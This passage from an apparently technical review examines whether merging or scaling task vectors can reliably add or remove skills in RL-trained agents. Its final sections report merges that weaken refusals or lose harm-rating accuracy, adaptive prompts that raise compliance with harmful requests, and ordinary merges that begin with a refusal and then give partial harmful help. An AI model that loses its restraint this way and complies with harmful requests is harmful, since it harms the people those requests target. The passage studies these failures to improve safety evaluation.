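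Xie and colleagues also measured the share of the experts' gains that merging kept. They merged three RL experts at a time and reported results for the best merging method for each model. Qwen3-8B kept 99.0% of the gains and Qwen3-1.7B kept 87.3%, averaged over two sets of tasks. These figures are better evidence for an effect of size than scores that include the base model's own ability. Across four models, merges kept 96.6% of the gains when the experts had learned mathematics, instruction following and database queries, but only 87.9% when all three had learned to act in interactive environments, which is closer to an agent's work.

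Developers of the largest agents still tend to combine experts by training. DeepSeek used on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates its own attempts and learns to match the relevant expert's predictions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites the performance loss often seen in weight merging as one reason.

Based on this evidence, adding skills to this kind of agent should usually work if the developer tunes the task vector's strength, but removing skills should be less reliable. Rounding can also distort very small edits. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that RL moves weights so little that a 16-bit storage format distorts a combined update. For a weight near 0.02, a change of 0.0001 rounds up to 0.00012, the smallest step the format allows there. Halving the task vector's strength would halve that change, which would then round to zero.

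### A pretrained model moved far from its base

Song and Zheng give an upper bound on the damage from averaging two trained networks:

$$L\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)\big)\le\frac{M}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2,$$

where $M$ is the steepest curvature the loss can have. If the networks share a base and their task vectors are perpendicular with length $\ell$, the squared distance between them is $2\ell^2$ and the bound is $M\ell^2/4$. Making both vectors ten times as long raises it a hundredfold. The actual damage may be far smaller because most directions are flatter than the steepest one. Still, the base doesn't appear in the formula, so by this measure a shared base helps only by keeping the networks close together.

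Longer training made merges worse in image and language models, which suggests that heavy RL training would too. The training method may also matter. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports a sharp loss barrier between two versions of one base model trained by different methods, RIFT and DPO. Part of that barrier comes from the DPO version's longer answers, which the test penalized.

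A developer can avoid much of this by using the RL-trained model as the new base for merging. Suppose RL has moved a model from $\theta_0$ to a distant $\theta_{\text{RL}}$. Copies fine-tuned briefly from $\theta_{\text{RL}}$ have short task vectors relative to it, however far it is from $\theta_0$. Adding a skill from one of these copies to $\theta_{\text{RL}}$ could then work about as well as adding a skill to a lightly trained model.

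Undoing something the agent learned during the long RL run is harder. The vector $\theta_{\text{RL}}-\theta_0$ contains everything it learned there, so scaling the vector down weakens all of it. Aissi and colleagues' robot policy lost most of its ability when they moved its weights only a tenth of the way back to the vision-language model it came from. Removing one behaviour would require a vector that isolates it, and attempts to isolate skills this way failed for half of those in the ten-task robot policy.

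### A large network trained by RL from scratch

This kind of agent is still mainly a plan. Fortune (2026) reports that David Silver, a prominent RL researcher, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. His investors Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company will build an agent that learns entirely from its own experience, with no pretraining or imitation.

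On this evidence, averaging two such agents trained from different random weights would fail unless their hidden units were aligned first. Song and Zheng cite a proof that sufficiently wide two-layer networks become linearly connected, but a large agent would have many more layers, and depth raised the barriers between image classifiers. Alignment would also be difficult if the agents used attention layers, which have symmetries that reordering units can't undo.

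Editing a single agent of this kind looks more promising. Copies trained further from it would share its unit order, and because the trained agent is already capable, they might need only small changes. A network can be a good base without having learned from text. No published experiment appears to have tested this approach on a large agent trained from scratch, so this extrapolates from pretrained models.

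### Does failure in small controllers predict failure in large agents?

Averaging separately trained controllers usually ruins them, but that is little reason to expect weight arithmetic to fail on today's large RL agents, which share a pretrained base. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues merged experts built on the same large vision network, the result worked well with a pretrained base and no better than chance without one. Since failure without a base doesn't predict failure with one even in the same network, failure in a drone controller is hardly evidence that merging will fail in a language model.

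Extending results from the small controller to a large agent is more reasonable if the agent was trained from scratch, since the two then differ only in size. But in image classifiers, the effect of size depended on whether the networks grew wider or deeper.

Some merges of small controllers fail for reasons that neither a larger network nor a shared base would fix, such as tasks that require different actions in the same situation, or errors that grow through feedback. To tell which kind of failure they have, developers could merge controllers fine-tuned from one capable policy. If that works, the original merge probably failed because the controllers lacked a shared base, a problem that large pretrained agents needn't have. If it still fails, conflict between the tasks is a more likely cause and is worth testing for in the large agent.

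### Does success in language models predict success in any large agent?

The success of weight arithmetic on large language models doesn't imply that it will work on any large agent. The starting point matters too, since the vision network above was large but its size didn't help without pretraining. The result also depends on how far training has moved the weights, which is the main uncertainty for a model given a great deal of RL.

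Even a large pretrained network can fail after merging when its outputs control a robot, as OpenVLA did. Merging's success in language models is therefore good evidence mainly about agents with the same base, similarly modest weight changes and the same kind of task. That success has mostly been in adding skills, so it is weaker evidence about removing them.

### Why good merging scores don't establish control

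A high average score can hide rare failures. If an agent makes no mistakes in $n$ independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, since $(1-3/n)^n\approx e^{-3}\approx0.05$. After 300 clean tests, the rate could be 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million tasks. Merging studies typically report average scores on a few hundred test questions per skill. Those scores can show whether a skill survived, but there are too few tests to establish that a dangerous action is rare enough.

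A merge can also keep one safety behaviour and lose another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google language model. One learned to rate how harmful a medical request is on a four-level scale, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Harm level correct | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
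|---|---|---|---|
| Rating expert | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal expert | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE, then TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Someone who checked only refusals would conclude that safety training had survived. The task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, but the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer. If the curvature were equal, the refusal vector would harm the rating expert 16 to 25 times as much as the rating vector would harm the refusal expert. Choudhary and colleagues then cut the refusal expert's training examples to the number the rating expert had seen. The merges still rated at most 20.0% of requests correctly, so the difference in the amount of training data doesn't fully explain the loss of rating accuracy.

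Merging in a useful skill can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, depending on the base model. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges from three base models, adding either a mathematics skill or a version of the model trained to refuse less. They measured how often the merged models complied with a fixed list of harmful requests. Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 20% and Llama 3.1 8B with 17%, and adding mathematics didn't raise either figure. Mistral 7B started at 48%, and either addition raised it to between 51% and 65%.

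The fixed list also missed failures that appeared when the testers adapted their prompts to each model. Compliance among the Qwen mathematics merges rose from 10–24% to 28–38%, while the Llama merges stayed at 12% or below. Compliance in the unmerged Qwen model also rose, from 24% to 48%, so merging didn't create the weakness. A developer who used only the fixed list would have considered the two families equally safe.

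Scaling down the weight changes from fine-tuning can also remove a model's restraint. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that when two instruction-tuned models were moved part of the way back to their pretrained weights, their scores for avoiding toxic text fell to about the base models' level, between 43% and 60%. If a model learned its skills and its restraint in the same stage of training, scaling down the weight changes from that stage reduces both.

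### Methods for preserving safety in a merge

Several methods try to protect safety training during a merge. As Ma and colleagues describe them, SafeMERGE treats layers selectively according to their role in safety, while other methods mask the weights that safety depends on. Their own prototype, SubSafe-Merge, removes part of the task vector before adding it. It compares the base model with a version that no longer refuses, finds the main directions $S$ in which their weights differ, and uses

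$$\tau'=\tau-P_S\,\tau,$$

where $P_S\tau$ is the part of the task vector that lies along those directions. If refusal depended only on the first of two weights, a task vector of (−0.3, 0.8) would become (0, 0.8).

This removed the damage from task vectors that directly undo refusal, without reducing the model's other abilities. It doesn't repair a base model that was already easy to manipulate, and it misses harm that comes from other directions. *AlignMerge* (2025), which limits how far a merge may move a model from its safety training, reports that some ordinary merges began with a refusal and then gave part of the harmful help, another failure that a simple test could miss.

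All of these experiments measured what a model writes in response to a request. For an RL agent, restraint also includes staying within its permissions and stopping when told to, possibly after hundreds of steps. A test of control would need to run the edited agent through long tasks in which it could fail to do either, and report the worst results for each behaviour as well as the average. None of these studies tested a merged RL agent this way.
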